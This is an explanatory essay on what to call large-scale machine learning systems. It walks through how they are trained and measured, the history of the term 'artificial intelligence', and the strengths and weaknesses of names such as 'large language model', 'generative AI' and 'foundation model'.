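# What to call large-scale machine learning systems, and what progress by scaling implies for the name

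## What are these systems, and what does a name for them have to do?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build systems that write prose and code, answer questions, produce images and carry out tasks on a computer. These systems have no settled name. In December 2025 Cole Wyeth, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, reviewed the available names and found none adequate. He thought "LLM", for large language model, described the systems of a couple of years earlier better than the current ones, and "frontier model" did not cover models behind the frontier. "Generative AI" struck him as a buzzword that suggested video-making more than anything dangerous, and plain "AI" was not specific. He complained that repeatedly having to choose among these names slowed his writing and perhaps his reasoning.

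People who disagree about what to call these systems mostly agree about how they work. A neutral phrase is *large-scale learning systems*, meaning neural networks trained on broad data with very large amounts of computation, together with any tools that engineers build around them. Most of the rival names refer to just one part or stage of these systems, so the parts and stages need some explanation.

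### How the systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Engineers call the units "neurons", though the likeness to brain cells is loose. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Their values come from training rather than from programmers writing them by hand. According to Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean*, a modern network may have hundreds or thousands of layers and billions or trillions of parameters.

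Training reduces prediction error. For a language model, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, one quarter gives about 1.39, and certainty gives zero. An algorithm then works backward through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Kaplan and colleagues typically repeated this step 250,000 times per model, each time on about half a million tokens.

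Developers call this pretraining when they do it on a huge and varied body of data. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage of development that uses the most computation, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens.

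Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because pages that contain one question often contain several. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. DeepSeek combined these methods. It trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, each on examples and then by reinforcement learning, and finally trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. After post-training,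 a model still outputs one token at a time, but its outputs are no longer meant to be the most likely continuation of a web page, which is one reason people disagree about the term "language model".

Using a model takes computation, as does training it. A reasoning system writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer, and longer chains take more computation. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference reasoning makes with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line, and settled on the coffee bean. Extra computation during use can partly make up for a model's smaller size. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the smaller of its two models performs comparably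 to the larger one on reasoning tasks when given more computation for thinking, though it remains weaker on factual knowledge. Claims about what a model can do should therefore state how much computation it was given.

Most users never use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Adding more software can turn a model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. This software, called scaffolding, gives the model access to tools such as a web browser, a file store or a memory. For example, the model outputs a request to open a file, the scaffolding opens it and feeds the contents back as new input, and the model outputs its next request. *A name for the things that AI companies are building*, a LessWrong post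 that took up Wyeth's complaint, proposes the name "neuro-scaffold" and defines it by this loop. The definition excludes a chatbot that displays one reply and waits for the user, because it has no such loop.

### How to measure the scale of training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb covers dense language models, those in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

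C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derive the factor of six by counting operations. To process one token, the network multiplies once by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, for about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out each parameter's share in the error, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The rule leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in an input to one another. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their inputs were only 1,024 tokens long, but it may no longer be small for inputs of a million tokens.

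Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Running time on chips is one way to picture such a number. Besides the rule above, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an estimate that multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieve. One worked example assumes chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. On those assumptions, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 3.5 million chip-hours, or roughly fifteen days on 10,000 chips.

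These figures have consequences under European law. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate text, audio, images or video generally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, it may also count as posing systemic risk, which brings further duties. The worked case falls between these two thresholds.

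The size of DeepSeek's larger model depends on which parameters are counted. It has 1.6 trillion in total, but each token passes through only 49 billion of them, fewer than the dense model in the worked case has. Engineers call this design mixture of experts. The rule gives about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining if N is the total, and about 9.7 × 10^24 if N is the active part. The lower figure is the better estimate because idle parameters require no multiplications. It is just under the systemic-risk threshold, but too close to tell which side the model falls on, because the Commission also counts post-training and tolerates an error of 30 percent.

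### Reference and description

A name identifies the things a speaker is referring to, and it also describes them by suggesting to the hearer what they are like.

A name can pick out the right thing while describing it falsely. Pencil lead contains no lead and consists mainly of graphite and clay, but anyone who asks a stationer for a packet of leads will still get the right thing. The false description does a little harm, since a parent who sees a child chew a pencil may worry about lead poisoning. A name can also be accurate but too broad to pick out the thing you mean. "Writing implement" is true of every pencil, but a customer who asks for one may get a pen.

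Arguments about AI terms often treat the two functions as one. In *AI terminology*, a blogger explains that he puts "AI" in quotation marks because the industry applies the phrase far beyond its meaning, which helps marketing and makes critical analysis harder. He also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who considers "spicy autocomplete" a good analogy for how large language models work but still recommends "AI", because people need an agreed term and already understand that one. The blogger is judging whether the term describes the systems accurately, and Willison is judging whether people know what it refers to, so both could be right. *Stop calling them labs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects to a description. It argues that "AI labs" makes profit-seeking corporations sound like harmless groups devoted to knowledge, but does not claim that the term leaves anyone unsure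 which companies are meant.

"Neuro-scaffold" has the opposite problem. Its inventor wanted a term that described only software design, with no claim about abilities or essence, so that people could settle any dispute over its use by inspecting the code. The definition is unusually clear, but commenters on *A name for the things that AI companies are building* still objected to the term. One said the compound is backwards, since the thing is a neural network with a scaffold around it, not a scaffold made of neural material. Another predicted that the word would not catch on, and several thought "agent" was already too well established to replace. What a word refers to depends on a shared habit among speakers, which even a careful definition cannot create.

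Specialists may be able to tolerate a name that describes the systems badly. They know the systems at first hand and can ignore what the words suggest, just as a stationer knows that pencil lead contains no lead. Someone who reads the name in a headline or a statute has less knowledge to correct it with, so a name that works well in a laboratory may mislead the public.

### What a name can be built on

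The descriptive part of a name has to refer to some feature of the thing named, and the names in use for large-scale learning systems refer to six different features.

| Feature | What decides whether the name applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Method | How engineers built and trained the system | Neural network, deep learning, neuro-scaffold |
| Size | How many parameters, or how much training compute | The "large" in large language model |
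| Output | What the system produces | Generative AI, image generator |
| Role | What people use it for, or build on top of it | Foundation model, assistant |
| Rank | Where it stands among the models of its time | Frontier model |
| Ability | Which tasks it can perform, and how well | General-purpose AI, artificial general intelligence |

Many names mix these. "Large language model" combines size with the kind of data the model handles, and "agent" covers both a role and an ability to act with little supervision. The European rules also mix them in "general-purpose AI model". They define such a model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the working test that CADE reports uses training compute and the kind of output. Regulators have a reason to prefer such a test, because a company can count operations from its own records, while there is no agreed list of tasks to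 try.

Some of these features are much easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone who uses a system can see its output. Developers have records of its method and size but often keep them private. Checking its rank requires comparing it with every serious competitor. Ability is the hardest to check, partly because results vary with the computation and tools available to the model. Bengio and colleagues also note that researchers have no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities and that test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. "Artificial intelligence" is a name based on ability, because their glossary defines it by the performance of tasks that typically require human intelligence.

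## How did the field come to be called artificial intelligence, and why did researchers often avoid the name?

"Artificial intelligence" began as the name of a research project, at a time when no machine fit the description well. In August 1955 four scientists asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy taught mathematics there. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had developed the statistical theory of information. The term in their proposal's title lasted about seventy years before the US executive branch replaced it in September 2026.

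McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to learn how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. Their seven topics were computers, language, "neuron nets", the difficulty of calculations, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought.

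Neuron nets were early neural networks, so the approach behind today's large-scale learning systems belonged to the subject from the start. The proposers accepted that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of them. The name "artificial intelligence" does not imply that view, which helps to explain why the name survived when developers began to get their best results from much larger machines.

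### Why McCarthy chose the name

The proposers did not explain their title, and McCarthy's own explanations date from three decades or more later. In a draft called *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he traced the name to his disappointment with a collection of papers that he and Shannon had begun to assemble in 1952. Shannon wanted a modest title for the book so as not to seem arrogant, which ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence, and they settled on *Automata Studies*. (An automaton here is an idealised machine that moves among a set of internal states according to its inputs.) Many of the papers they received struck McCarthy as pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". His *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) repeats the phrase and adds that he was disappointed by how few of the papers dealt with making machines behave intelligently.

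McCarthy also had a technical reason for abandoning automata. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir of him (2024), he had tried as a student to model a brain and its environment as two interacting automata, and the mathematician John von Neumann encouraged him to write the idea up. McCarthy dropped it because the automaton's structure would not explicitly represent what the brain knew, and he wanted computers to reason about explicit knowledge. The trained neural networks now called artificial intelligence do not store their knowledge as explicit statements either, so in this respect they are closer to the approach he rejected.

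McCarthy also wrote, in a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, that he had invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener had coined that name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea was feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature and corrects it. McCarthy thought the concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him.

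In the same review, McCarthy denied that the Dartmouth group had set out to study human behaviour, except as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks. He saw AI as a branch of computer science and not of psychology, though the name is easy to misread in this respect. When an interviewer for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) spoke of computers imitating intelligence, McCarthy objected to the verb. He related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. The proposal he signed in 1955 is less clear on the point, since its conjecture is about machines that "simulate" intelligence.

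These recollections deserve some caution. McCarthy wrote the 1987 draft without consulting documents, and in 2007 he remarked offhandedly that he had to call the workshop something. He also had a vague feeling that he had heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" before, but he never tracked it down. He mentioned his disappointment with *Automata Studies* in 1987, 2006 and 2007, so it is the best attested of his reasons.

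### "Complex information processing"

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked at the RAND Corporation and at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, called the work "complex information processing". With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved theorems in formal logic. By McCarthy's account, only they and Arthur Samuel of IBM came to the Dartmouth project with results from working programs, while he and Minsky had theories. The most advanced research of 1956 was therefore being done under a rival name.

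In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) wanted a word that meant only "man-made", but his dictionary listed "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" among the synonyms for "artificial". He noted that people call a piece of coloured glass an "artificial" sapphire, but call a man-made stone with the same chemistry as a real sapphire "synthetic". The name "artificial intelligence" may therefore lead people to suspect that the intelligence is fake. His group's other phrase, "simulation of cognitive processes", had the same problem, because "simulate" can also mean "counterfeit".

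"Complex information processing" avoids the insult, but it is too broad because it also describes a large payroll system. Simon eventually accepted that "artificial intelligence" was here to stay and thought it might be easier to rid the phrase of its bad associations than to drop it. He expected people to grow so used to it that it would stop attracting empty rhetoric. He was right that it would last, but people still argue over the word.

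McCarthy believed that his term won because researchers came to see the importance of putting their long-term goal in the name. In *The Dartmouth Conference* he also said that the organisations that resisted it longest contributed little to the subject, which is hard to reconcile with the achievements of Newell and Simon. As evidence of the name's value, he recalled that in 1958, when he and Minsky asked Jerome Wiesner, who ran an electronics laboratory at MIT, to support an AI group, Wiesner was enthusiastic rather than puzzled. The interview for the Computer History Museum gives a more ordinary explanation, that Wiesner had promised to support six graduate students in mathematics and did not know what to do with them.

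### "Machine learning"

Samuel's work on checkers gave the field a second lasting term, "machine learning." *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that after eight to ten hours of playing time, a computer had learned to play better than the person who wrote its program. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter in judging a position, but not how much weight each deserved.

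The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, mainly by a weighted sum of features such as an advantage in pieces. In its simplest form of learning, it stored positions from past games with the scores it had computed by looking ahead. If the program searched three moves deep and reached a stored position, that position's score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Saving the new score could let it look even further ahead in a later game.

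Samuel described his work as programming a computer to behave in a way that people would call learning if a human or an animal did it. "Machine learning" is therefore an analogy, as "artificial intelligence" is, but the claim is smaller and easier to check, because one can compare how well the program plays before and after it has had experience. Samuel wrote in the 1959 paper that learning from experience should eventually remove the need for much detailed programming. *Arthur Lee Samuel*, a biographical web page, notes that the paper does not contain the popular definition credited to him, which calls machine learning the field that lets computers learn without explicit programming.

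The new term also covered neural networks. Samuel distinguished his own method from a "Neural-Net Approach", in which rewards and punishments would train a randomly connected network. He thought that approach should lead to general-purpose learning machines. His own method was far more efficient, but a programmer had to start again for each new application. He thought practical neural-net devices were a long way off because the networks that engineers could build or simulate in 1959 were so much smaller than the nervous systems of animals.

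Nothing in Samuel's account of his experiments suggests that he chose the term "machine learning" to avoid the words "artificial intelligence" and placate his managers at IBM. The timing could suggest otherwise, since McCarthy recalled that IBM became intolerant of AI in 1959, the year of Samuel's paper, and stayed so until about 1983. But AI Magazine's obituary, *Arthur Samuel*, dates his work on learning to 1949, before anyone had proposed the Dartmouth project, so the term described what he had been doing for a decade.

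### Why researchers dropped "AI"

Later researchers had stronger motives for avoiding the name. Some pioneers had made very large claims. Simon and Newell wrote in 1958 that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn and that create". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books cited that sentence in criticizing the field a quarter-century later, when publishers and enthusiasts were making similar claims for newer programs. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, had warned in 1976 that his colleagues were misleading themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs.

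The field lost funding when its results disappointed. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a hostile report in 1973, which according to McCarthy brought on one of the periods when British funding was scarce. In a televised debate, McCarthy asked him why AI researchers should give up after twenty years when physicists had failed to master turbulence in a hundred, and Lighthill replied that the physicists should give up too.

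In the United States, the collapse came after a boom. In the early 1980s, companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. *Machinery of the Mind*, a book about the research of that period, reports that a common refrain at the 1984 convention of the field's American association was that AI had "finally come of age". Within a few years, the market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software had failed. Companies found large collections of rules expensive to maintain, and government support shrank. Researchers came to call such a period an "AI winter".

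The *Preface to the Issue, "Artificial Intelligence"*, in the journal *Daedalus*, argues that the name implied a machine that might soon replicate the human brain. It argues that without the name, early researchers might have exaggerated less, but there would also have been less incentive to create such an ambitious enterprise.

From the late 1980s to the 2000s, many researchers described their work as machine learning, pattern recognition, data mining, knowledge-based systems or computational intelligence. John Markoff reported in the New York Times in October 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided "artificial intelligence" because they feared that others would take them for dreamers. Accuracy was probably another reason, since "machine learning" was a more exact description of work such as fitting statistical models to credit-card records. The American Association for Artificial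 Intelligence and the main international conference both kept "artificial intelligence" in their names through the field's worst years. It is hard to say how many people switched out of embarrassment and how many for accuracy, since the same label served both purposes.

### "Deep learning" and the return of "AI"

Neural network researchers were also unwelcome in much of the AI community. For decades the dominant approach was symbolic, using programs that manipulated explicit statements and rules, as McCarthy, Newell and Simon had recommended. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) recounts the history of AI as a conflict between this approach and the "connectionist" one based on neural networks, and says that the symbolic camp long mocked and ostracised its rival. According to Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, the field was ready to abandon neural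 networks by the 1970s.

Neural networks came back under a new name, "deep learning", which spread after 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto published a way to train networks of many layers by first training one layer at a time. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. The term is slightly narrower than "neural network", since a network can have just one layer between input and output, but nearly all the networks that companies now use are deep. The name also had the advantage of sounding new and suggesting profundity, though having many layers does not make a network profound.

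In 2012 a network that Hinton built with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a prominent contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its five guesses included the right label for about 85 percent of the pictures, against about 74 percent for the runner-up. The idea was decades old, but the graphics chips and the roughly one million labelled photographs that made it work were recent. Patrick Winston, a professor of AI at MIT, told Discover that there had been no impressive results "until computers grew up". His explanation is nearly the opposite of the one in the Dartmouth proposal, and it supports what Samuel had suspected about size.

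Companies then revived the older and grander term "artificial intelligence". Facebook opened a laboratory called Facebook AI Research in 2013, OpenAI took its name in 2015, and Google renamed its research division Google AI in 2018. Cardon and colleagues observe that deep learning succeeded under this name although its descent from the field of artificial intelligence is not straightforward. Connectionists were returning to a name that had once included them, since neural networks had been a topic of the Dartmouth proposal and Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on them.

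### The AI effect

Supporters of AI have often complained that critics stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, a habit researchers call the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up around 1970 by defining intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet. If the complaint is right, critics will never accept the name "artificial intelligence" for a working system.

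Chess is the usual example. Shannon proposed a chess program in 1950, and researchers long treated the game as a good test of machine reasoning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, and many people concluded that chess required calculation more than intelligence. McCarthy seems at first to agree. In 2006 he counted chess and off-road driving programs among the greatest successes of the engineering approach to AI, but observed that a chess program does not know that it is a chess program.

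McCarthy, however, had kept the same standard. He had been asking for common sense since a 1959 paper, well before any program played chess at a high level, and Deep Blue lacked it. Others did change their minds. Some of them had good reason, because they had assumed that a machine able to play great chess could do much else, and Deep Blue showed that this was false. The AI effect is a fair complaint only where people lower their opinion of a task merely because a machine has done it.

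Image recognition later showed the opposite effect. Before 2012 specialists generally called the work computer vision or machine learning, but when the programs became good at it, the public and the companies started to call it AI. Machine translation followed a similar course. The reputation of the name at the time may better explain all these cases. Successful programs tended to lose the "AI" label when it was an embarrassment and to gain it when it became an attraction.

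### Jordan's complaint

This second tendency irritated Michael I. Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In a widely read 2018 essay, he argued that most of what the public called AI had been known to specialists for decades as machine learning, a field that draws on statistics as much as on computer science. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* reproduces a passage in which he writes that McCarthy apparently coined the term to set his logical programme apart from Wiener's, which had close ties to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory. According to Jordan, Wiener's programme had since come to dominate under the term McCarthy coined, though he expected this to be temporary.

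Jordan feared that talk of imitating human intelligence would draw attention away from practical problems like the one his essay describes. An ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy showed white spots near the heart of the fetus, which appeared to signal a raised risk of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the statistics behind the warning came from a study that had used a lower-resolution machine, and he concluded that the newer machine was probably showing harmless noise as spots. The danger came from applying old data to new equipment and had nothing to do with whether computers could think. In a 2021 interview with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he added that the term "artificial intelligence" led people to believe computers contained intelligent thought that was competing with humans, which he denied.

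Machine learning was part of AI from the beginning, so calling it AI is not a misuse of the term. The Dartmouth conjecture mentions learning before any other feature of intelligence, and Samuel presented his learning program at the Dartmouth workshop. Jordan's historical contrast between logic and learning fits McCarthy's own preferences but not the project he named.

Jordan's practical point does not depend on the history. A hospital or bank buying a program to estimate risks learns more from the term "machine learning" than from "AI", because "machine learning" prompts it to ask what data the program learned from. The narrower term is less useful for a system that writes code, answers questions and operates a computer, because it is accurate but applies equally to a spam filter.

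## What does each current name pick out, and where does it fail?

"Machine learning" covers spam filters as well as ChatGPT, so researchers and companies have looked for narrower names for the newer systems. A name for the whole class of large-scale learning systems can fail by excluding a system that belongs or including one that doesn't. "Reasoning model" and "agent" apply to only part of the class, so they should be judged by whether they pick out the systems speakers mean.

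### "Large language model"

The phrase "large language model" is older than the systems it now brings to mind. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a 2007 paper by Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google, used it for enormous tables of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. To estimate the chance that "tea" follows "cup of", a program divides the table's count for "cup of tea" by its count for "cup of". If the counts are 300 and 1,000, the chance is 0.3. A correction called smoothing keeps the chance above zero for sequences that never occurred in the text. Google's tables had up to 300 billion n-grams, drawn from up to 2 trillion tokens, more than six times the amount of text OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The tables involved no neural network and could not follow instructions, but they were very large and met the textbook definition of a language model, which only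 has to assign probabilities to upcoming words.

Researchers disagree about how much more the modern term requires. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, complained that scientists, journalists and legislators were using "LLM" without a clear definition, and proposed three conditions. The model must be able to generate text from a given context, be pretrained on a large body of text (they suggest at least a billion tokens of English), and be used for transfer learning, which means applying what it learned in pretraining to other tasks. An n-gram table can meet this definition, and tinyBERT, a compressed model with only 4.4 million parameters, can too because Rogers and Luccioni measure "large" by data.

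*From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts two stricter definitions. One requires hundreds of billions of parameters. The other covers only models designed to write, which excludes BERT at any size. Google released BERT in 2018 after training it to fill in words missing from sentences such as "I like __ sprouts", and it is mainly used to represent text for other programs.

What counts as "large" has also kept changing. BERT had up to 340 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of how academic fields use these models, gives a typical range of billions to hundreds of billions of parameters and acknowledges that the definition is still changing.

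*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the word "language" is too narrow, because the models represent texts and whatever those texts record about the world, and language is only part of that. The name made sense when programs could barely produce a grammatical sentence, because researchers were hoping to build a model of language. The paper suggests "cognitive models" as a more fitting name today but keeps "language model" because the term would be hard to change. "Cognitive model" would cause confusion, since psychologists already use it for theories of how the human mind works.

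In September 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "a bit sad and confusing" that LLMs have little to do with language, and said the name was historical (quoted in Willison 2024). He described the models as a general technology for the statistical modelling of token streams. The tokens need not be pieces of text. A developer can cut a picture into small patches, represent each patch by an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and train a network to predict the next patch as it would predict the next word. Karpathy said tokens could also represent audio, molecules or choices of action. He suggested the name "Autoregressive Transformers or something". "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A Transformer is the network design, published by Google researchers in 2017, that most of these models use.

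Karpathy is right about the method, but "little to do with language" is too strong for the systems that companies sell. Developers pretrain them largely on text, and people instruct them in words. His alternative would also fit a Transformer trained only on molecules, which could not answer a question about anything else. It would leave out the many image generators that use diffusion, a method that starts from random noise and refines the whole picture in steps. "LLM" leaves those out too. Karpathy himself still used "LLM" in February 2026, when he described "LLM agents" as a new layer on top of LLMs (quoted in Willison, 2026).

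### "Generative AI"

"Generative" had a technical meaning in statistics long before the term became widely known. A discriminative model learns the probability of a label given an input, P(Y | X). A generative model learns the probability of an input and a label occurring together, P(X, Y), so it can also produce new examples, as *Generative AI* (2023) explains.

In the technical sense, a simple spam filter can be generative AI. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 emails are spam, and that "prize" appears in 40 of the spam messages and 6 of the others. A generative filter learns how common spam is and how often each kind of email contains the word. It uses those figures to calculate that a message containing "prize" has a 40 in 46 chance of being spam, or about 87 percent. A discriminative filter learns to output something near 87 percent directly. Only the generative filter can also produce a new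 spam message, by drawing words according to how often they appear in spam, though the result would be very poor.

In its popular sense, "generative" describes a model's output. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a paper on copyright, says that a generative model has many reasonable outputs for one input. For example, "In the summer, I like to go to the" could end with "beach", "park" or "mountains". The paper acknowledges that generative and discriminative models both use conditional probabilities. *Generative AI and Foundation Models in Medical Image* (2026) distinguishes them by quantity of information. Generative systems turn a short request into a long text or a picture, while discriminative systems reduce a scan to a diagnosis. This test classifies uses better than models, because one model can do both. A lawyer who asks a model to draft a contract gets far more information out than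 she put in, but if she gives the same model a two-hundred-page contract and asks whether it has a termination clause, she gets a one-word answer.

Nobody in particular launched the popular term "generative AI". AI Business' *There's No Such Thing as 'Generative AI'* (2023) dates its sharp rise to the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and image generators were already popular. The term suits those products but fits CLIP badly. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions, and it scores how well a caption matches a picture without generating either. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* nevertheless lists CLIP as generative because people can use it to produce descriptions of images. The term also emphasizes the wrong thing for a system that books a flight, because the customer wants the ticket and cares little about the text produced along the way.

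### "Foundation model"

Unlike the other two names, "foundation model" has a known origin. In August 2021 a large group at Stanford University opened a Center for Research on Foundation Models and published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). The report defined a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. Self-supervision is training without human labels, such as next-token prediction. The report's examples were BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP.

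The definition relies partly on method, but the name comes from the model's role. Engineers had usually built a separate model for each task, but now they were adapting a few large ones. An improvement in one model could therefore benefit hundreds of products, and a bias or security flaw could spread to all of them. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a word that conveyed this dependence to people outside machine learning. They also wanted to say that the model was incomplete and that "poorly-constructed foundations are a recipe for disaster".

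The group that chose "foundation model" had considered many alternatives. "Language model" was too narrow, because the class included models of images and proteins. "Self-supervised model" described only the training objective. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. "General-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" conveyed the models' range of uses but not that they were unfinished, and "task-agnostic model" described how developers trained the models but not what this meant for later applications. According to Bommasani and Liang's *Reflections on Foundation Models*, the group also discussed "base model", "platform model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", and decided after several weeks of debate and a tournament among the candidates.

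Percy Liang, the center's director, later said in an interview, published as Snorkel AI's *Stanford professor discusses exciting advances in foundation model evaluation* (2024), that his group chose the name partly because they felt "language model" undersold the models' potential. This reason is somewhat at odds with the warnings in the report. A name chosen partly to raise people's estimate of the models was likely to sound like praise, however it was defined, and many researchers heard it that way.

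#### Malik: no contact with the world

At the center's workshop on 23 and 24 August 2021, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called the term "foundation models" "horribly wrong", according to a Wired report quoted on Slashdot. He was not hostile to the technique of pretraining a model and then fine-tuning it, which his own group had helped to pioneer in vision. Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, objected that the name made these models sound like the basis for all AI research. He held that flexible intelligence develops through perceiving and acting in a physical world, as a baby's does, and that a model trained on text has no such grounding. He called the models "castles in the air", though he considered them useful.

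Bommasani and Liang replied in October 2021 that grounding was important and that foundation models could have it. CLIP had learned from images paired with text, and another model, MERLOT, from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. They also denied having called the models the foundation of AI. They wrote that the word "foundation" described what the models do for the applications built on them.

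Later work supports Stanford's view that such models could go beyond text. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements as tokens. Developers now commonly train a single model on text, images and sound. This answers Malik only in part, because watching videos of people pouring water is different from pouring it and seeing it spill. His argument also implied that models without a body would remain narrow, and he wrote in 2021 that language models had shown their power only in "narrow" settings. Systems trained mostly on recorded text and images have since become useful for programming, research and office work, so a lack of bodily experience has limited them much less than he expected.

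#### Davis: no understanding, so no foundation

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, denied that the models understood language at all. He told the technology magazine Tech Monitor that they were "not foundational for AI, or anything else". He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the case at length in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), which compared the models with an operating system. Programmers can build a word processor on an operating system because it stores and retrieves files with near-perfect reliability, and GPT-3 was far less reliable. When Marcus and Davis described a thirsty person adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. They also cited the linguist Allyson Ettinger's finding that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

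Their comparison to an operating system weakens part of their argument, because an operating system is a good foundation even though it understands nothing about the letters people write on it. A foundation needs to be reliable, and understanding matters only as far as reliability depends on it.

Their record on reliability is mixed. Marcus and Davis doubted that a foundation model could even convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner, because the models were poor at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database. Scaffolding has removed that obstacle, since a model can now request the exchange rate and have a program do the multiplication. Karpathy judged in February 2026 that coding agents had basically not worked before December 2025 and basically worked since. But agents are still unreliable at long tasks in ordinary computer programs. In September 2026 Snorkel AI described OSWorld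 2.0, a test of 108 such tasks, on which the best agents fully completed only 20.6 percent, a rate too low to be acceptable in an operating system.

Davis was right that the models were not bedrock. Liang agreed at the time, saying in Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, "In fact, they are shaky foundations." But Davis was wrong that they would be a foundation for nothing, because developers have built many products on them. The two sides were using "foundation" differently, and people can keep building on a foundation for quite a while even if it is unsound.

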